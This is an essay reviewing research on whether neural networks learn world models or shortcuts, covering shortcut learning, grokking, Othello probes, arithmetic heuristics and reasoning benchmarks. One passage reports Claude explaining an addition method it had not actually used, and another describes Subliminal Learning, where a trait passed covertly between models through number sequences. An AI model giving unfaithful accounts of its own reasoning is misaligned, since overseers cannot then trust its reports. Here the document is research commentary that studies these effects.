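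Different networks also tend to find the same hidden patterns, which helps explain why an adversarial example made for one often fools another. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples may just be defects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. The hidden patterns are real and help predict a photograph's class, but they may not be much use for anything else.

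### When the pattern belongs to the hospital

A pattern can also be predictive because of how the data was collected. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that John Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other.

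Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. On new X-rays from the same systems, it gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it 93% of the time. At a third hospital, this fell to about 82%. The network could also be trained to identify the hospital system from the image, and did so correctly more than 99.9% of the time, partly from metal markers that technicians placed beside the patient. Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital would have scored 86% on the original test, so much of the network's apparent skill could have come from recognising the hospital.

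The metal markers were visible, but a radiologist would have ignored them. Some patterns that specialists cannot see are much more reliable. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a network could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it identified which was which about 97% of the time, in two separate groups of patients. Eye doctors hadn't known that such photographs contained this information. A pattern that people miss can therefore reveal something new about the body or merely reflect an incidental feature of the hospital, and a good score on data from the same source isn't enough to determine which.

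Language models can also pick up hidden patterns. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made one model prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only when both models had started from the same or closely matched parameters.

Shortcuts are hard to train away because once a network has learned an adequate rule, further training does little to make it learn another. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) developed methods that make networks learn a wider range of features. These methods overcame misleading correlations in simple settings, but in language modelling, several of them did no better on out-of-distribution text than simply combining independently trained networks.

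### Do larger networks see more like people?

On one well-known test, larger networks have become more like people, which suggests that scaling does not simply produce ever more cryptic patterns. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. Most networks chose the shape only 20–30% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a much larger network, trained on about 4 billion images, that chose the shape 87% of the time. Its pattern of mistakes was also the most human-like on a standard set of comparisons.

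Size may not be the cause, though. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports near-human shape bias in a ResNet-50, a network more than 800 times smaller. It was trained on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved over time, as they do in a child's vision. The network beat every other network in the comparison, including some trained on far more data.

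The test may also measure something other than a preference for texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed one kind of information from images at a time. Without texture, a standard ResNet-50's score fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Without local shape, the small details of an object's outline, it fell to 0.28, while people still scored 0.76. The network seems to have relied mostly on local shape. A network of the same size with a better training recipe scored 0.62 without local shape, so better training can make a network more human-like without making it larger.

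Training with language also helps bring networks closer to human vision. In the same experiments, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) similarly found that guidance from language shifted small image networks from relying on texture towards relying on shape. This makes sense, because captions mostly describe things that people notice. But *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that models combining vision and language still differ systematically from people when they use changes in a surface's texture to judge how far it slants.

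Comparisons with the brain are less encouraging. Researchers record neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while the monkey looks at pictures. They fit a formula that predicts the neurons' activity from the activity of a network's units, then test it on other pictures. For years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted the neurons' activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this stopped at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At that accuracy, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity, and more accurate networks explained less.

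An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), found the same decline across 135 networks. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted the neurons' responses no better than another with 74.3%. These recordings used only 14 pictures per monkey, too few to support a precise trend, but three other sets of recordings showed a similar decline.

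To find out why, Linsley and colleagues compared the parts of a photograph that networks used with the parts that people marked as important in an online game. The most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks. When researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the networks matched the monkeys' neurons better. So these networks could use more human-like evidence, but training for accuracy did not particularly favor it.

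These results are compatible with the growing shape bias. In the test with the elephant-skinned cat, a network has to choose between two cues on the object, while in an ordinary photograph it can also use everything around the object. A network could prefer shape to texture and still use the watermark. The evidence doesn't suggest that networks are moving steadily towards either human or alien vision. As they improve, they learn whatever patterns help with their task, and how many of these people would recognise depends heavily on the data and how engineers score the answers.

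### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that large networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are like two shadows of the same object, and a good enough learner might recover that object from either.

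"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with image networks using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each caption, it found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. It then did the same for the pictures in an image network and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those from the image networks. Among 78 image networks, the more capable ones also agreed more with each other.

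Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. Colour is an example of this similarity. Networks that learn only how often colour words occur near each other in text arrange the colours much as people perceive them.

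The agreement is still modest. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with 1,024 pairs, but far short of a shared picture of the world. Huh and colleagues leave open how much of the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that other measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items at once, give even unrelated representations a score above zero. The score rises with the length of the lists of numbers a network uses. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Larger networks have longer lists and more layers, so they can appear to converge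 when they don't.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures, recalculating the best match many times, and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between agreement and a language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the overlap of neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

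This conclusion may be slightly too narrow. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length of links. Larger networks agreed more about these links too, even after the same correction, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. But only about 6% of the agreement remained when the distances also had to match closely, so networks agree much less about how far apart items are than about which items belong together.

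Networks could agree perfectly and still be wrong. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) treats whether representations agree, whether they are converging and whether they are accurate as separate questions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that someone relying on convergence alone could mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. This is a practical worry because research on adversarial examples has found that separately trained networks also agree on non-robust features. If networks all train on the same flawed data, they can all learn the same shortcut.

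### Epicycles

Krishnan compares language models to Ptolemy's astronomy. In the second century, Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with combinations of circles, without knowing the law of gravity or that the planets orbit the Sun. Krishnan calls the process that produces a pattern its generator, and argues that networks mostly learn the pattern and only sometimes find the generator.

In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle near the Earth. This works because what we see from the Earth combines two real motions. If both orbits were perfect circles, the position of Mars relative to the Earth would be

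p(t) = 1.524 e^(2πit/687) − e^(2πit/365)

Each term is an arrow turning at a steady rate, with time in days and distance in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. The first represents Mars's 687-day orbit around the Sun. The second represents the Earth's yearly orbit, which is subtracted because we watch from the Earth. Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to the first arrow and his epicycle to the second. He set the ratio of the epicycle's size to the large circle's at 39.5 to 60, or 0.658, and the modern figure is 1/1.524, or 0.656. He also moved the centre of the large circle away from the Earth and let the speed vary, which closely approximates the elliptical orbit that Kepler later discovered.

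Ptolemy predicted well because his circles captured much of the real geometry. He needed only one main epicycle for each planet, so the familiar story of astronomers piling epicycles on epicycles is mostly a myth. But enough circles can approximate almost any repeating path, even a square one that no planet could follow, so a good fit is little evidence for the method.

Ptolemy's model of the Moon failed on a quantity it wasn't fitted to. It predicted the Moon's direction fairly well, but it made the Moon's distance vary from about 34 to 64 times the Earth's radius. The Moon should therefore sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, and anyone can see that it doesn't. His model of Venus had a similar problem. It always kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, so Venus could never look nearly full, but in 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it does.

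Circles fitted to the motion of Mars also don't help predict the path of a new object, such as a comet or a spacecraft that has just fired its engine. Newton's laws apply to both once we know the forces and the starting position and speed. The laws also help us learn from prediction errors. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation to work out where an unseen planet must be to pull it off course, whereas someone fitting circles could have just added another circle. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the position he calculated.

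A fitted pattern can therefore work for centuries as long as the same process keeps producing the same kind of observation. It becomes unreliable when the question, the object or the circumstances change. The pneumonia network failed at the third hospital because the link between hospital and disease didn't hold there.

More data helps most when it is of a new kind. Another thousand measurements of the Moon's direction might have fit Ptolemy's model, but a few measurements of the Moon's apparent width would have ruled it out. Huh and colleagues expect training on many tasks to work the same way, with each new task eliminating some of the representations that handled the earlier ones. Compression can help too. Ptolemy's model of each of the five planets contains a circle tied to the Sun's yearly motion, and treating these circles as the Earth's orbit replaces five separate facts with one.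 A learner with limited storage would have a reason to make the same simplification as Copernicus, though discovering gravity would also require the idea of a force.

Krishnan's evidence that networks usually stop at the epicycles is suggestive but limited. It includes Krishnan's experiments with small transformers trained on artificial worlds with simple rules, and another group's network that predicted planetary orbits well without learning the law of gravity. As a footnote to the essay points out, the orbit study shows only that this network did not learn the law under one kind of training, not that it couldn't represent it. Krishnan also grants that models sometimes find the generator when the data are varied enough, and that step-by-step reasoning helps them correct a wrong pattern. Krishnan still predicts that scale alone will probably not be enough, and that serious failures will look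 like stock-market flash crashes, in which trading programs that normally work well suddenly meet conditions their rules don't fit.

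## Do trained networks contain models of the world or collections of shortcuts?

Ptolemy described his circles in writing, so later astronomers could see exactly how he made his predictions. A network's method is spread across its parameters, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it from those parameters and from the numbers that pass between layers. They have found exact rules in some networks, collections of heuristics in others, and sometimes a mixture of the two.

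### Addition as rotation

The clearest case of an exact rule comes from clock arithmetic. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and any other whole number can replace the 12.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table. It got almost all of those examples right within 1,000 training steps, but showed little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps. After nearly a million, it got almost all the unseen examples right too. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. With the formula x³ +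 xy² + y, however, the networks only memorised their examples, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations.

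An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour turns the hand by 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine instead of an angle, so it has to combine them using two rules from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

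The position of 9 has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and the position of 5 has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The rules give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the position of 2.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the combined one. The right answer scores 1, but neighbouring positions on a circle of 113 are 3.2° apart, so the closest wrong answers score 0.998. To separate right from wrong answers more clearly, the network uses five circles, on which the hand goes round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively in 113 steps. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.990 on the second. If all five circles count equally, its total score is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

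Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five circles made its predictions much worse, while keeping only the five circles cut its loss by 70%.

They also followed the network through training. It memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the rotation method, but its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance rose sharply only when the network then shed the memorised answers. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the parameters, drove this change by making a memorised table hard to maintain. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never grokked. The argument that limited storage favours rules over tables therefore holds in at least one network that researchers have analysed in detail.

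*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method, rotation, in another network, which generates pictures of the answers. Networks can also learn a different method, nicknamed "pizza", or run several methods side by side, according to a summary in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

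Multiplication seemed messier, because researchers who looked for rotations found a jumble of every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they had been using the wrong mathematical tool. The network had learned to turn multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power, and it could then use rotations to add the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that looks disordered may therefore contain a simple rule that nobody has yet recognised.

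### The Othello board

A board game is more like a world than addition is. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. In new games, its preferred move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't have been recalling whole games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

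To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the numbers inside the larger one. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the encoded board. They adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions fit the edited position rather than the game it had been given, as they should if it relied on the encoded board. Over 1,000 positions, its list of legal moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can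 reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Training had included no positions like these, so the network must have been working from the encoded board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. This encoding makes sense because the same rules then apply whichever player is about to move.

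These experiments refute the general claim that a system trained only on sequences of symbols cannot form a model of what the symbols describe. But a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, while text leaves out much of what it describes, so the experiments don't establish that language models have a good model of the world.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and treats results of this kind as a sign of abstract, systematic reasoning. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on Li and colleagues' network, suggests something less impressive. It found that the network works out the state of the game with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, whereas a person learns one rule about trapped discs and applies it everywhere. The investigators couldn't rule out that the network had also learned such a general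 rule, but their best guess was that it had only the heuristics. One reader suggested that this might be close to the best design for such a network, which might have to store a separate copy of a general rule for each part of the board anyway.

The two findings are compatible. The encoded board is a world model in the sense used here, because it mirrors the game and the network uses it to choose moves. The network uses the heuristics to keep that board up to date.

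*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello can use their internal representation of the board for a new task. The researchers trained their own Othello networks, assigned each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and retrained the networks on a small number of labelled games. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71. The trained networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves, which is understandable because their original training had never rewarded them for telling such boards apart.

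### Sums in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of a much larger task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They gave each model prompts like "226 − 68 =" and found which parts mattered by replacing their internal values with ones recorded while the model worked on a different problem. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers.

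Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as the first number being even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to such patterns. Each pattern gives only a weak clue, but several together can pick out one answer. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 numbers. If a second clue favours answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third clue favouring answers below 165 would leave only 158.

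Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching units off. When they removed all the units for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got most of the fitting sums right because other patterns also supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes, it usually had plenty of relevant heuristics, but they gave the right answer too little support.

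Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table. This seems right, but "bag of heuristics" exaggerates the contrast with the rotation network, which also adds up several clues. No single circle in that network clearly separates the right answer from the closest wrong answers. Its clues are better because together they always give the right answer, whereas the language models' clues sometimes don't. The test also gave the models little chance to add the way children learn at school. Llama 3 treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it had no separate digits to carry from. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read one digit at a time might work differently.

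Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something in between in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, added 36 and 59. One route estimated that the answer was about 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate the answer's last digit, 5. If the estimate is off by no more than four, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The estimating student in the first section used the same method.

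The last-digit route is real arithmetic. It works for any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9, and the model also used it outside sums, for example to work out the year a journal volume appeared. The estimate is a heuristic. For two-digit numbers it can be good enough to make the whole method exact, but for longer numbers a rough estimate leaves too many possible answers. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had evidently learned how people explain addition separately from how to add, so its explanation did not reveal the method it had used.

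### Planets without gravity

The orbit experiment behind Krishnan's comparison with Ptolemy also comes from Vafa and colleagues. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

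They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using this law all along, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force elsewhere. Its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them in each of five sets of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they applied the same procedure to a system that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

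The comparison is slightly unfair because the network needed to know each planet's mass but had little chance to learn it. A heavy planet follows nearly the same orbit as a light one would, so its path reveals almost nothing about its mass. But this can't explain why the network also got the effect of distance wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to discover a law that depends on them.

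Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network given 100 earlier positions still learned something closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's law. A probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from inside the network with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When they gave the network just the last two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

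Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. Over a short time Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) / |r(t)|³ × (Δt)²

where r is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. With no long curve to extend, the network had to work out how much the path should bend.

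So a transformer can represent and learn something close to Newton's law. But the Keplerian networks made better predictions, because using many earlier positions helps to average out noise, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured them. Liu and colleagues also relied on knowledge that a scientist studying something new would lack. They limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more, and their probe found the force because they knew to look for it.

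### Two networks, one picture

A network can give the right output for every input it will ever receive and still have a poor internal structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour. The pixels are the only possible inputs, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, which shows everything that unit does.

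Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw exactly the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and bred new ones from them, with no final image in mind. The researchers trained the second to copy that skull using ordinary gradient descent. The units inside the two networks looked completely different. The evolved network built the skull from a few meaningful features, such as its symmetry. The trained one had what they called a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They compared it to badly organised software, full of copied code and special cases. When they varied individual weights, the evolved network produced much more sensible variations of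 the skull.

Kumar and colleagues worry that large models have the same problem. If a model uses separate mechanisms for the arithmetic in calculus and the arithmetic in physics, learning a better method in calculus won't improve its physics. They expect the damage to be worst at the edge of human knowledge, where there are few examples to copy and a model has to extend general principles.

The experiment shows that two networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still have different internal structures. It is much weaker evidence about language models. The trained network had to draw only one skull, so it gained nothing from learning symmetry as a reusable idea. The evolved network descended from others that drew different pictures, and parts that could be varied usefully were more likely to survive. A language model has to deal with millions of different subjects,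 which should favour reuse, although the arithmetic results suggest that this variety doesn't remove the patchwork. Kumar and colleagues present the problem as a hypothesis and don't claim that gradient descent always causes it.

### What more training changes

If scaling turned heuristics into rules, internal structure should become cleaner as training continues. Nikankin and colleagues checked this in Pythia, a model with published copies from many stages of training. They found that more training improved the model's collection of heuristics, with no sign of an early method giving way to a better one. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at every stage they examined, from 23,000 to 143,000 steps, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

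Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, measured the change more continuously in a simpler setting. A small program with three hidden states produced strings of the letters A, B and C. An ideal predictor can't see the current state, so after every letter it updates its estimate of how likely each state is. This estimate is a tiny world model. Earlier research had shown that transformers trained on such strings develop something similar.

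Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps, and used a probe to compare their internal estimates with the ideal ones. The error in the estimates and the excess loss in predicting the next letter both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. We would expect this if scaling laws reflect gradual improvements in a network's internal model and not just a growing stock of memorised cases. The two trends are correlated, but nobody has yet shown that the better estimates caused the better predictions.

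One network trained for ten times as long. Sometime after 10 million steps, its internal estimates stopped getting closer to the ideal, moved slightly away from it and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed near the ideal on its way to the best approximation it could express. So even in this very simple world, the network may have settled on a slightly wrong model.

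### Understanding as a matter of degree

Several philosophers have concluded from results like these that it makes little sense to treat a network's understanding as all or nothing. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands some property of a subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, the model is stably connected to the subject, and the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and it helps to predict the data better than chance. Systems can meet these conditions to different degrees, so understanding ranges from none in a system that only memorises to a lot in one whose compact model works in a wide range of circumstances.

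Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet the conditions, but calls their understanding fractured. Their internal quantities often don't correspond to natural ones, such as force, and the systems don't explicitly derive their answers from more basic principles. They also tend to rely on many locally reliable fragments where a scientist would want a few general laws. Freeborn mostly applies this to subjects with clear rules, such as geometry and games, and treats language models as a harder case. For language models, one has to ask first whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

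Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide understanding into three levels. The lowest is having concepts. Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern responded to photographs and to descriptions in different languages, and when Anthropic's researchers amplified it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The next level is connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of how things change, as the Othello network does with its board. The highest is finding a principle that unites many facts, and the best example is grokking. A single model can work at all three levels and also rely on crude heuristics, sometimes in the same task.

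In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) then ask what this means for people deciding whether to trust a model. They compare a language model to a jury that meets in relays. Each day new jurors read the notes left on the table, some reason well and others badly, and in the end the jury gives a single verdict. In people, one ability is usually a good sign of others. If a doctor can explain a disease well, we reasonably expect them to recognise it too. This inference is not reliable for language models. Claude, for example, explained a method of addition that it hadn't used.

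Queloz and Beckmann would therefore credit a model with understanding when it has sound mechanisms, uses them reliably in the right cases, and lets them determine its answer. This standard is useful because a model can fail it in different ways. Claude's method for adding two-digit numbers meets all three conditions fairly well. The Othello networks represented the board well enough to choose legal moves but didn't use that representation when they had to label positions, a difference that a high benchmark score can't show.

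They also object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken. Parallel mechanisms can make a system more robust. When Nikankin and colleagues removed one kind of heuristic, the others still produced many correct answers. But Kumar and colleagues' example of calculus and physics suggests that duplication can hinder learning, since an improvement to one mechanism doesn't reach its duplicates. A model with many overlapping mechanisms may therefore be dependable on familiar problems but slow to apply a new idea from one subject to another.

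None of these accounts would satisfy someone who takes understanding to mean conscious thought. But they reduce much of the remaining disagreement to smaller questions about which mechanisms a model has and when it uses them.

### From small networks to frontier models

The small experiments show what training can produce, but they are much weaker evidence of what it usually produces. The grokking networks trained on a few thousand examples thousands of times, while a large language model trains on most of its text only a few times. The long delay before generalising also depends heavily on the conditions. Nanda and colleagues found that it disappeared when a network had enough data, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, could produce it with images, language and molecules or remove it from arithmetic. We shouldn't expect a frontier model to memorise for months and then suddenly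 generalise on everything at once. It may still form particular rules gradually, as the small networks did before their test scores improved.

The direct evidence from large models favors heuristics, which Nikankin and colleagues found in a model with 70 billion parameters as well as in smaller ones. But their study covered short sums, and researchers have not explained any frontier model nearly as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained their tiny network. Even that explanation took a great deal of manual work. Large models also contain many more mechanisms, and some may look like heuristics only because, as with multiplication, nobody has found the right way to describe them.

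In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests that today's methods may be steering large networks away from general rules. The essay proposes training much larger networks for relatively few steps on small, varied and carefully filtered data, with settings that discourage memorising. Such networks would do badly until late in training and then, Gwern hopes, generalise as people do. Gwern calls the essay speculative but suggests clear tests, including hard arithmetic and resistance to adversarial examples.

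Current models can also follow an exact rule by writing out the steps, a method most of these experiments left out. Nikankin and colleagues and Anthropic both studied answers that a model produced without writing any intermediate steps. A model that does write them can work through a long sum one column at a time. Each step then requires only one of the 200 facts about adding two digits and a carry, and the written text keeps track of the rest. Heuristics that are reliable for single digits would therefore be enough to carry out a completely general procedure. The general rule would be in that written procedure, and a researcher who examined only how the model produces each token could easily miss it.

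## Where do large models fail in ways that understanding would prevent?

A model can write out the steps of a general procedure even if the mechanism that produces each token is a patchwork, so researchers also need to test its finished answers, though such tests can mislead. In the early 1900s, a German horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong otherwise. The horse was watching for small movements that people made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

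The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the horse Clever Hans in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and argues that researchers should test AI with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. Pfungst tested Hans by changing something that wouldn't have mattered if the horse could add. Researchers can similarly test a language model by changing irrelevant details of a question or giving it an unfamiliar kind of problem. If its performance falls, it was probably relying on something other than understanding. The change mustn't make the problem harder, though, because that would lower anyone's score.

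### School sums with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school maths problems from the popular GSM8K collection, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. The new versions required the same reasoning, but 21 of 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new ones. Some of the originals may have been in the training data.

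Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores between versions as evidence of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. But chance alone could produce this much variation. If a model gets 80% of questions right on average, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of about √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so its best and worst scores across 50 sets could easily be 15 points apart. The fall in the average score is better evidence, though it was negligible for GPT-4o.

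Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 18 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Showing the models several solved examples of the same question did not fix this.

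The models may have treated every number in a school problem as relevant, as it usually is. Children do the same. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an answer from the two numbers.

### Puzzles with thousands of moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason in writing on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero on larger ones. Near that point they also began to write less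 reasoning, although the puzzles were getting harder. Giving them the solution procedure made no meaningful difference on this puzzle or on a less familiar one with fewer moves. The paper concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.
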